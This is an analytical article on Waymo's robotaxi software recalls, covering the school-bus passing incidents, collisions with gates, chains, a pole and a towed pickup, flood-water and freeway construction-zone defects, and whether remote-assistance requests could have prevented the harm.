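Here too, neither NHTSA's account nor Waymo's explanation establishes whether the car sent a request for help. If the software missed the signals, the car could have sent no request because it appeared to be passing an ordinary parked bus. That would be a simpler reason than the one in the recall report.

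Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. The school districts soon confirmed that there had been others.

### Austin's 19 cases

The Atlanta video prompted the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to review footage from the cameras on its own buses. Its general counsel's office sent Waymo the results on 20 November in a letter headed *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code § 12-1-73* (2025). The district had found 19 cases of Waymo cars driving past its stopped buses since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In the most alarming case, a student crossed in front of a Waymo car. Moments later, the car drove past the bus while the student was still in the road, then went through a crosswalk and an intersection where all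 the other vehicles had stopped.

Waymo told the district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. Five of the 19 cases happened after that letter, and Austin ISD concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

The complaint about speed is easier to support than the complaint that the updates did not work. According to the recall report, the fix began to reach the cars on 5 November and reached the last ones on 17 November. Much of the fleet was probably still running the defective software on the day Waymo reassured the district, and some or all of the five cases may have involved cars that were waiting for the update. TechCrunch's article dates the five cases to after 17 November, which would make them much stronger evidence against the fix, but the district's letter counts from 5 November. Waymo also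 ties a citation from 14 November to the defect. None of this excuses Waymo's letter, which gave the district the impression that the danger had passed when the repair had barely started.

On 1 December, two weeks after the last car had received the update, another Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin. This was a clearer test of the fix, and the district said it showed the fix had not worked, as Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* reported. By 5 December the district had counted 20 such incidents.

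Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman quotes the district's police chief as saying the company "did not agree with our risk assessment".

The two sides did agree to run a test, according to an interview with Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). In early December, he offered Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars, and the testing lasted four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," he said.

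The test unsurprisingly failed to end the problem. Using several makes of bus in a parking lot can show whether a car recognizes different lights and stop arms, but it is a poor way to reproduce the defect in the recall report. That defect depended on what the software predicted about other vehicles, and so perhaps on traffic that a parking lot doesn't have. Ekbatani's article gives no results from the test, so the cars may have behaved perfectly there.

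By mid-January 2026 Austin ISD had counted 24 cases. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gives 23 in an article published two weeks later, and it is unclear why the figures differ. By the higher count, the district recorded five more cases in the eight weeks after its letter, compared with an earlier average of 1.5 a week. The passes therefore continued at a slower rate, even allowing for school holidays in those weeks, but there were too few cases to tell much about how well the fix worked.

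### What one defect cannot explain

Waymo's report describes only what happened "in certain circumstances" after one release, and there is good evidence that some of these incidents had other causes. News coverage nevertheless often presented the recall as the explanation for all of them.

The dates are the strongest evidence that the defective release did not cause every pass. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported that the city's schools had recorded six cases since May 2025, the latest on 11 November. A case in May cannot have come from a release dated 20 August. Austin's cases go back to the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Waymo did not deploy the release widely until mid-September and knows of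 no event from the defect before 22 September. Its engineers were studying an increase in passes, which suggests that cars had passed buses before.

The defect affected cars that were "stopped or stopping" for a bus, so it may not explain every case in the videos. Hafezizadeh said that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, which would fit the defect, but he added that some did not stop first. Fox Business likewise reported that the cars in the Austin videos slowed or stopped only in some cases, and FOX 7 Austin described several that kept accelerating past buses as students got on and off. A car that never slowed had probably not detected that it had to stop, so there would have been no stop for the rule about priority vehicles to override.

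Even a car that stops and then drives on does not necessarily have the recalled defect. A stop arm carries a stop sign, so the software may have treated it as an ordinary one, where a driver stops, checks and goes. On bus footage, this would look much the same as software that stopped correctly and then determined that the car was in the way. The decision data that NHTSA requested from Waymo could show which explanation is right.

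Some of the cases may also have had other causes. Waymo connected 12 citations with the defect, while the two school districts had recorded 26 cases between them by the time of the recall. Because a case does not always lead to a citation, the difference between these numbers is not a count of unexplained cases. But the recall report does not attribute all 26 cases to the defect.

Waymo's later repairs also suggest that the problem was partly one of recognizing the buses' signals. The November release included unspecified "other enhancements" to the cars' behaviour around school buses. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the company was evaluating each incident and developing fixes, some of which were already in the software, according to *Waymo school bus austin safety robotaxi*, an article on a news aggregator site. He also said that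 Waymo was working with Austin ISD to collect data on "different lighting patterns and different conditions". Waymo would not need data on lighting patterns if it only had to change the order of two priorities.

Most likely, Waymo's cars were already occasionally passing stopped school buses for several reasons, and the August release added another that made the problem worse for about two months. If so, cars could still pass stopped buses even if a fix for the added cause worked as designed.

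### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the fix was adequate and to identify what caused the later incidents. A recall query reviews a finished recall and can lead to a demand for a new or wider one. The agency said it had identified "a large number of reported incidents". Most of those it had found during PE25013 happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said every car had the fix.

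That does not prove the fix failed. The defective release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while about fifty weeks passed between the end of the roll-out and the opening of the query. If NHTSA's count covers both periods, half of the incidents could fall after the fix even if the weekly number had dropped by about four-fifths. (This ignores school holidays, changes in fleet size and any incidents before September.) A fair comparison would require knowing how often the cars met stopped school buses in each period. Peña told a local news station in January that the cars safely navigated thousands of such encounters a week, as Blad reports. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each vehicle, but the figures do not appear to be public.

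NHTSA's request to Waymo was also broader than the recall. It covered any pass of a bus that was preparing to load, loading or finishing loading, as well as any pass with the stop arm extended. Some of the later incidents may therefore be unrelated to the rule about priority vehicles. The later incidents show that the remedy did not end the passes, but not whether the recalled defect remained, whether other errors were responsible, or how much the rate changed.

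The total number of incidents NHTSA counted is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's opening document. The document lists eight traffic citations from the Austin school district, far fewer than the number of cases the district counted, and Bot Mutiny could not explain the gap.

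The query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". This is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because the later incidents could have clustered in the winter. But a lack of citations doesn't show that no car passed a stopped bus, since somebody has to record the pass and issue a citation, and the first known event in Waymo's own recall report drew none. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Waymo's statement also suggests that it was still receiving citations in or shortly before March, at least three months after it had finished installing a fix that it considered sufficient.

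No authority has published a cause for the later incidents. The NTSB is also investigating the Austin cases and had not determined a probable cause when it issued its preliminary account in March 2026. On 2 December 2026, NHTSA still listed its query as open, with no activity since the day it began.

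## Gates, chains, poles, flood water and closed lanes

Between February 2024 and June 2026, Waymo filed five other software recalls, over a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, gates and chains, flood water, and closed freeway lanes. In some of these cases the software did not recognize the hazard, and in others it recognized the hazard but responded wrongly, much as it had when it prioritized getting out of the way over waiting for a school bus. "Recognized" here means that the software detected the object or condition, even if it then underestimated the danger.

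The distinction matters because only a car that has recognized a hazard could send a question about it.

Waymo does not state in any of the five filings whether a car asked for help before or during the error, and the crash reports cited below mention no such request. Every Waymo event in this section therefore has the grade "the record does not say".

NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in May 2024. The agency's *PE24016 Open Resume* describes collisions in which the Waymo car was the only vehicle being driven. In *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), NHTSA demanded all video of any remote assistance in each incident. In a second letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), it asked what warning anyone inside or outside the car would have had that something was going wrong. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public.

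### Chains and gates

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles, but Waymo had at least 1,500 on the road by then, according to Carrier Management (2025). The rest had presumably joined the fleet with newer software.

Waymo attributes the 16 collisions to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded after detecting it. Waymo does not say how many collisions had each cause.

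Chains are hard to detect partly because they are thin. Many lidars sweep their laser beams across the scene in a stack of nearly horizontal lines, and a narrow object can fall between two of them. Suppose that neighbouring lines are 0.1 degrees apart (an illustrative figure, not the specification of Waymo's sensors). At 30 metres, the gap between them is 30 m × tan 0.1°, or about 5 cm. A taut, horizontal chain 1 cm thick fills about a fifth of that gap, so if the chain could be at any height relative to the lines, a line would cross it in roughly one sweep out of five.

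| Distance to the chain | Gap between lines | Sweeps in which a line crosses a 1 cm chain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 5.2 cm | about 1 in 5 |
| 15 m | 2.6 cm | about 2 in 5 |
| 10 m | 1.7 cm | a little over half |
| 5 m | 0.9 cm | all |

The illustration leaves out a lot. A sagging chain crosses several scan lines, a laser spot has some width, and a camera may capture what the lidar misses. But it still shows why a car might detect a chain late or only intermittently.

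A federal rule called the Standing General Order (SGO) requires companies to report certain crashes. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) describes one that happened on a clear morning that May in Tempe, Arizona. A car turned left into a parking lot at Arizona State University and hit a chain hanging at the entrance at 3 mph. At that speed a car can stop within about a metre, and at that distance a lidar like the one in the illustration would have crossed the chain on every sweep, so gaps between the beams do not explain the collision.

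So the car probably had some data on the chain, and interpreting it was the harder problem. A chain produces a thin row of points with open road visible behind it. Driving software has to ignore some small clusters of points, because rain, exhaust and blowing leaves produce them too, and a filter that removes those might also remove a chain. Or the software may have recognized the chain but braked too late. Waymo's report does not establish which happened.

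The collisions with moving gates are easier to interpret. Waymo reported that in Scottsdale in January 2024, a car tried to enter an apartment complex while an automatic gate was closing, and the gate hit the car's rear corner. In a report filed that March, Waymo described a car that approached another automatic gate on a rainy night after the gate had started to close. The right side of the car hit the gate. Neither report establishes what the software had detected.

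In a third report, from Scottsdale that August, Waymo said the car slowed and moved left in response to a closing gate, but the gate still hit its front right sensor. The software had recognized the gate but had either misjudged how fast the gap would close or started to respond too late.

In its first letter, NHTSA wrote that several of the incidents under investigation involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". That description seems fair for a gate but a bit harsh for a thin chain, which people sometimes miss too.

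Waymo says that before NHTSA began its investigation, it had already identified chains and gates as an area for improvement and was working on updates. These culminated in a software release dated 7 November 2024, which reached the whole fleet by 26 December. Waymo claims the release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no figures. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the roll-out, and it is unclear which version that car was running. The company's Safety Board decided on the recall in May 2025, over four months after the last car got the update.

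Some problems with gates remained after the new software. Waymo reported that in May 2025 a car in Chandler, Arizona, drove east through a gate opening in a parking lot at 9 mph and hit the gate's raised track with its underside. In June another car did the same at 10 mph, and Waymo described the crash in nearly identical words. The public copies of the reports omit the addresses, but the matching direction and wording make it likely that this was the same gate. A raised track is neither a chain nor a gate, so the software may have treated it as road surface.

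### The pole in the Phoenix alley

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. According to The Drive, the person waiting for the car heard the crash, and the alley was lined with poles that stood at street level inside yellow lines.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to be true at the same time for such a collision:

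- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface.
- The perception system had assigned the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the software would react to and avoid.

Waymo does not define the damage score, which presumably estimates how much harm a collision with an object would do. A planner needs such an estimate because driving over a paper bag is usually better than braking hard for it. A low score led the car to treat a solid pole as something it did not need to avoid.

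This would rarely matter on most streets, because a pole usually stands behind a kerb, and a hard edge in the map keeps the car on its side of the kerb whatever the pole's damage score. The alley had no kerb, and its whole surface was driveable apart from the poles, so when the car moved to the side to stop, neither the map nor the damage score kept it away from a pole.

On his blog, Safe Autonomy (2024), Koopman asks how a low damage score for utility poles could have survived reviews, simulation and road tests. The four conditions suggest that the wrong score had no visible effect as long as a kerb, a parked car or a central path kept the cars clear of poles. Koopman gives part of this explanation himself, guessing that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble and that pulling over exposed the fault.

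His account of the mechanism goes further than the evidence. He writes that the software correctly identified the object as a utility pole and that a setting made hitting any utility pole acceptable, though he admits to some speculation about how that setting worked. Waymo does not say that the software identified the object as a pole or that all poles had low scores. It lists the low score as one of four conditions, which suggests that the score was not low for every pole.

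Koopman also argues that there was no mapping error and that the map change was only a workaround. But Waymo said it updated its maps to meet "Waymo specifications" near poles, which implies that the map of this alley had not met them. Koopman is mostly right that the change was a workaround, because a car that needs a line on a map to avoid hitting a pole in plain view has a more serious fault than a missing line. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian also relied on a wrong edge in its map.

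Waymo updated the software between 29 May and 3 June 2024, and by 6 June every car was using a map with the missing edges added. The filing describes the software change only as a better response to poles and similar permanent objects, but The Drive reported that it raised the damage score for those objects. The recall covered 672 vehicles, the entire fleet according to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*.

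The pole counts as a recognized hazard because the software must detect an object before giving it a damage score. Detection did not make a help request much more likely, because the low score meant that the software had registered no difficulty that would prompt one.

### Two cars and one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a shared center turn lane. The pickup's front wheels, which were trailing, had turned to one side, so it hung out at an angle, partly in the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up behind it in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

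This account comes from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Neither car had riders, and both were moving only slightly faster than the pickup when they hit it. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) blames a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the towed and towing vehicles, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly.

Waymo does not say what the software predicted. The filing limits the defect to towed vehicles that stay at an angle instead of tracking behind the tow truck, which is a hint. A trailer swings out in a turn and then falls back into line. If the software predicted that the pickup would do the same, the lane would have appeared about to clear, and the car would have had little reason to brake.

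The second collision is more informative than the first. The second Waymo car ran the same software as the first and met nearly the same scene, so once the first car had failed, the second was very likely to fail too. Human drivers have different habits, so if one in a thousand would misjudge this pickup, the next driver's chance of hitting it would still be about one in a thousand after another driver had hit it.

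Waymo called the towing arrangement "exceptionally rare", and it probably was. But rarity protects a fleet less than it protects a collection of individual drivers, because a strange object that stays on the road can cause the same failure in every car that encounters it. In Phoenix, two cars from a recalled fleet of 444 hit the towed vehicle within minutes of each other. The first collision evidently did not keep the second car away, and Waymo does not say whether anyone at the company knew about the first before the second happened.

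Identical software also makes repairs more effective because one fix can be installed in every vehicle, while a human driver who learns from hitting a badly towed pickup improves only their own driving. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 vehicles by 12 January 2024.

The fix may have been narrow, however. NHTSA's list of incidents includes a video from 13 May 2024, four months later, that the agency says shows a Waymo car repeatedly leaving its lane while following a towed tree in Phoenix. In its second letter, NHTSA asked how the software accounts for normally stationary things that appear to be moving, such as objects on a trailer. A social media video is weak evidence, and a tree on a trailer is a different problem from a pickup at an angle, but in both cases the object's motion depends on the vehicle pulling it.

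On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* explains that, at speeds over 40 mph, the vehicle could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" about another vehicle and be unable to avoid a collision. The explanation does not mention a help request, so it is unclear whether the car sent one. Misplaced confidence is a serious problem for any system that asks for help when it is unsure, because a confident prediction gives it little reason to ask, even when the prediction is wrong.

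### Slowing down for flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The water was too deep for the car to get through. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

Of the five recalls, this one is the clearest example of a car recognizing a hazard and responding wrongly. If the water is too deep to cross, a slow car gets stuck or loses control much as a fast one does. Slowing down makes sense for a puddle, and it might for water of unknown depth if the car uses the extra time to look and can still stop at the edge.

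Waymo says the defect meant that its cars tended to slow but not stop on "higher speed roadways", which suggests that they behaved differently on slower streets. The company does not explain why. The software may have treated stopping on a fast road as dangerous because a car behind might hit the robotaxi. That danger is real, and software that weighed it against a merely possible flood could easily keep the car moving.

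The word "potentially" suggests that the software's assessment of the water was uncertain, so the lack of information in the filing about whether the car requested help is an important omission. An agent looking through the cameras might have been able to tell a puddle from a flood. If the car made no request, the software may have treated slowing down as a sufficient response. In that case, the car would have failed silently even though it had detected the water.

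The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. On the day of the event, Waymo introduced an interim remedy that used weather-related driving restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. This reduced the number of floods the cars would encounter, but the filing describes no change to what a car would do if it encountered one. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May.

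### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo attributes this to software that wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

The first six events happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. The cars drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and entered construction zones that road authorities had planned. Waymo says the cars "did not recognize" the signs. These are the clearest cases of an unrecognized hazard in any of the five filings. The software treated the freeway as open, so probably nothing would have triggered a request for human help.

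Five events on one date also fit the pattern of the towed pickup. Because a closed ramp stays in place, every car with the same flaw can drive past the same sign. Waymo does not say whether the five cars used the same ramp.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April, the day of the flood. It restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures to improve how the cars identify closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. They had been driving next to the closed lane and moved into it between the cones.

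For the seven Bay Area cars, Waymo again gives both causes, joined by "and/or", without saying how many cars each applies to. It also does not name the hazards that the software was avoiding, which could have been slow traffic or debris. A car steering around something in its lane may enter a closed lane because closed lanes tend to be empty. A car that recognized the cones and still drove between them would have made the same sort of error as the cars that drove past school buses.

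The measures taken after Phoenix had not prevented this, and may have addressed the wrong problem. Advance notice of a planned closure helps a car that misses a sign, but may not help one that ranks dangers in the wrong order. On 19 May the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes.

In the first version of the filing, submitted on 17 June, Waymo promised only general improvements and "additional operational protocols". According to the amended version of 2 July, the new software recognizes freeway construction zones better, ranks them higher among the hazards, and slows the car if it may already be inside one. It also improves the car's response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo resumed some freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless vehicles had the new software.

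The amended filing is also the only place in the five recalls where Waymo mentions remote assistance. The company made operational changes that allow "more Remote Assistance capability", but only after a car has entered a freeway construction zone. Waymo does not explain what the remote agents can now do. The change suggests that they could previously do too little for a car in this position, but it does not show whether any of the 13 cars had requested their help.

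Waymo had problems with construction zones before 2026. In 2024, NHTSA listed driving into construction zones among the behaviours it was investigating, and its list included a car driving across an unpaved area during road work. The agency closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action, citing two Waymo recalls, as Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reported. Those recalls, filed during the investigation, dealt with poles and with gates and chains. Investigators had also learned of problems with construction zones, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* on CarComplaints.com.

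Neither recall had addressed construction zones, and nine months after NHTSA closed its investigation, Waymo's cars were driving into them on freeways. Nothing public shows that the earlier incidents had the same cause, so it is unclear whether NHTSA could have prevented the freeway events by keeping the case open.

### Crashes at other companies

Other robotaxis have similar trouble with stationary objects. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analysed crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. In 106 of them, a car without a safety driver ran forwards into an object, a parked vehicle, a person or an animal. Stationary and miscellaneous objects accounted for 88 of these. Chains, cables and ropes were common enough to have their own category, as were automatic gate arms. These forward impacts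 made up only about a tenth of the crashes involving light vehicles. In most of the others, another vehicle had hit the robotaxi.

In Zoox's most recent case, on 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi met heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Nobody had yet put out traffic cones, and the vehicle entered the area before braking hard, according to Carscoops (2026). Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles and describes software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". This was an unrecognized hazard, at least until the car braked. The defect description does not mention remote staff, so it is unclear from the record whether the car requested help.

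In May 2026, Tesla stopped blacking out the crash descriptions in its reports to NHTSA. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* covers all 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, which happened in Austin with a safety monitor in the car to oversee the software. Other road users caused many of them, often by hitting a stopped Tesla.

Several of the rest involved fixed or parked objects. In September 2025 a car turned left across a five-lane road into a parking lot entrance and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. Tesla's *NHTSA SGO crash report* notes that a safety monitor and a passenger were aboard. In October a car was going 18 mph when its mirror hit the hitch of a parked trailer, which was sticking out into the street. In January 2026 a car whose way through an alley was blocked backed into a wooden electrical pole at 1 mph.

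In May 2026, a Tesla in Dallas turned right into a parking lot and hit "a thin metal chain that was blocking the entrance" at 5 mph, according to Tesla's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) notes that this crash closely resembled the one in Austin eight months earlier, which also involved a chain. If Tesla changed its software after the Austin crash, the change did not prevent this one.

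Electrek suspects that ultrasonic sensors and radar could have helped Tesla's cars with such objects, but Waymo's cars, which have lidar, have hit chains too. Better sensors can provide more data on a chain, but the software still has to recognize it as a barrier.

Tesla's descriptions of these four crashes do not mention a help request, so it is unclear whether any of the cars asked for help. They rarely include what the software had detected. A safety monitor was in the car that hit a chain in Austin, so having a person inside may not prevent such a collision, although it is not known whether the monitor saw the chain.

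Remote operators were in control during three other Tesla crashes into fixed objects. In July 2025 a car in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor asked for support. The operator took over, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. One person suffered a minor injury. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May an operator was guiding a car out of a dead-end street in Houston when it hit a tree stump hidden on a grassy slope at 2 mph.

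Somebody knew that the car needed help in each of these crashes, so they were not silent failures. They do not quite fit the grade "the car made a request" either. In both Austin crashes the monitor made the request, not the vehicle. In Houston the car was receiving remote support when it crashed, but Tesla's account does not establish whether the software had asked for it.

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in a Tesla crash report ended in a collision. This must be true, because an intervention that goes well produces no crash report. Tesla does not disclose the total number of interventions, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often its remote operators hit something.

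## Whether a request for help would have prevented the harm

A request for human help would not necessarily have prevented these failures. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin sent a question about a stopped school bus, and the person who responded gave the wrong answer.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB published a preliminary account of the incident on 3 March 2026 (investigation HWY26FH007). At about 7:55 a.m., an Austin ISD bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, an eastbound left-turn lane, and no divider. The morning was clear and the road was dry.

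An empty Waymo car coming the other way in the left-hand through-lane was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car and the vehicle behind it then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, without a crash.

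Six vehicles passed the bus, and five of them presumably had human drivers. The robotaxi therefore did no worse than most of the traffic, and it had done better until the answer arrived. If it had waited for the bus to pull in its stop arms, it would have obeyed the law without any help.

By then, every affected Waymo car had the software fix for the defect that caused the 2025 bus incidents. The fix probably could not have helped here, because the agent had just told the software that the signals were off.

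The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The criticism is fair, but the claim is more believable for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent proposes a path that a cyclist is about to enter, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. It is much harder for a car to reject an agent's answer to a question its software could not resolve. The car could still treat "No" as one piece of evidence and wait until its own sensor data on the bus supported that answer.

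The senator's staff also ask whether the agent lacked a US driver's licence or received outdated information because of a slow connection. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, whereas Waymo's staff without US licences work in the Philippines. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds would not hide stop arms that stayed out until after the car had passed.

NTSB's account does not establish what the agent could see, how long the answer took, or whether the agent misjudged the scene, misread the question or pressed the wrong button. It also does not establish how heavily the software weighed the reply. Markey's office writes that the car relied on the incorrect information, which is probably right, but NTSB gives only the order of events.

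The agency is also investigating other passes in Austin, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. Its account does not mention whether that car asked for help. According to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026), the agency later began investigating a pass that occurred on 25 March.

NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* page still listed the January case as ongoing in June 2026, and no later findings appear to be public. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

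### What a useful answer requires

The Austin car's request addressed the right issue but combined two questions, so "no" could mean either that the other vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions would have made the agent consider the signals on their own and made a mistake easier to trace.

Other cars might have asked about the wrong thing. Suppose one of the cars with the 2025 defect had stopped for a bus, wrongly concluded that it was in the way, and asked an agent whether the lane ahead was clear. The agent could have truthfully answered "yes", and the car would have driven past the bus. The same misreading of the scene would have caused both the question and the driving error. A help request is therefore most useful when the software has identified the right problem and lacks only the answer.

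The agent also needs a clear view. In Austin, the three westbound vehicles drove between the Waymo car and the bus, so they may have briefly hidden the stop arms from the car's cameras. A still image taken between flashes can also make a strobing light look unlit. A few seconds of video would solve both problems. Waymo's agents can rewind the feed, but it isn't publicly known whether this agent did.

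Finally, the agent has to be able to do more than answer the question in the prompt. An agent who receives a yes-or-no prompt about a lane and notices children beside a bus needs a way to tell the car to stay where it is. Waymo's agents may not always have one, since each can use only the tools they are certified to use. The tasks in Waymo's letter to Markey range from checking whether a car is clean or occupied to suggesting a path around an obstacle, but the company does not say whether every agent can tell a car to wait.

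Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time, and an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification until they have retrained. Agents therefore have reason to be both careful and quick. An agent who answers only the question on the screen may score well on both measures even if that question didn't concern the danger.

In the Cruise crash, by contrast, at least one remote operator apparently saw the pedestrian on the bonnet, but the car had not requested help deciding whether to move.

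### How far a car travels while it waits

A car that keeps driving at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) while it waits ten seconds for an answer travels about 180 metres. The table compares the distance travelled while waiting with the distance the car needs to stop, assuming firm braking at 5 metres per second squared with no delay.

| Speed | During a 3-second answer | During a 10-second answer | Braking to a stop |
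|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 7 m | 22 m | 0.5 m |
| 20 mph | 27 m | 89 m | 8 m |
| 40 mph | 54 m | 179 m | 32 m |
| 65 mph | 87 m | 291 m | 84 m |

If the answer is "stop", the car still has to brake after receiving it. At 40 mph, a car that maintains its speed while waiting ten seconds for the answer and then brakes travels 211 metres before stopping, 179 while waiting and 32 while braking. If it slows steadily and comes to rest as the answer arrives, it travels about 89 metres. If it brakes firmly at once and waits at a standstill, it travels 32 metres.

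A moving car gains a lot by stopping before it asks for help. But other drivers may run into a stopped car, especially on a freeway. The software must also recognize that there may be a reason to stop, which it failed to do in many of these cases.

Waymo's average answer time of "a matter of seconds" is hard to use in a safety argument because occasional waits could still last several minutes. Markey also asked for the worst-case time, but Waymo did not give it.

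Markey's office focuses more on network latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. It reports average one-way latencies of 100 to 300 milliseconds across the companies that answered, and a worst case of 500 milliseconds at May Mobility. At 40 mph, a car covers 9 metres in 500 milliseconds. That matters when a person is steering by remote control, but in remote assistance the car travels much farther during the seconds a person needs to understand the scene than during the network delay.

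### Stationary and moving cars

The table uses these distances to estimate roughly whether an answer could have arrived in time in the earlier cases. The last column gives a question that would have addressed the actual error. These questions are hypothetical, except in the January case.

| Case | What the car was doing | Time for an answer | A useful question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise pullover, 2023 | Had just stopped | Yes, if it had stayed still | Is anyone under or beside the car? |
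| School buses, 2025, where the car stopped | Standing still | Yes | Are the bus's signals still on? |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Standing still | Yes | The car asked it and got a wrong answer |
| Chains across entrances | Moving at 3 to 6 mph | Yes, if it had stopped first | Is anything blocking the entrance? |
| Flood water, 2026 | Approaching on a 40 mph road | Only if it had stopped short of the water | Is the water shallow enough to cross? |
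| Closed freeway ramps, 2026 | Approaching the ramp | Only if it had slowed well in advance | Is the ramp closed? |

The stationary cars are the best candidates for human help, because they could have waited ten seconds with almost no downside. In the bus cases, the law also required them to wait. Koopman proposed a rule for the Cruise car that would have kept it from moving until a person approved the move. A rule like that could have prevented the harm in both the Cruise and bus cases, if the person had answered correctly.

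When the obstacle is also moving, the gap closes at the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. Both Waymo cars that hit the towed pickup in Phoenix were going only slightly faster than it was at impact. If one had been closing at 5 mph, the gap would have shrunk by 22 metres during a ten-second wait for an answer. An agent might have had time to notice that the pickup was staying at an angle, but Waymo has not published how quickly its cars approached it.

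Sudden conflicts leave too little time for human help. In January 2026 NHTSA opened an evaluation of a Santa Monica crash in which a Waymo car hit a student on foot. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) gives a speed of 17 mph, or nearly 8 metres a second. A request for help would be useless if a person stepped out a second or two ahead of the car.

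Human help was more useful afterwards. According to the NTSB, a remote agent in Novi called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries.

### The San Francisco power cut

Even if a stopped car can wait, having cars stop and ask for help more often can cause problems. It did in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark.

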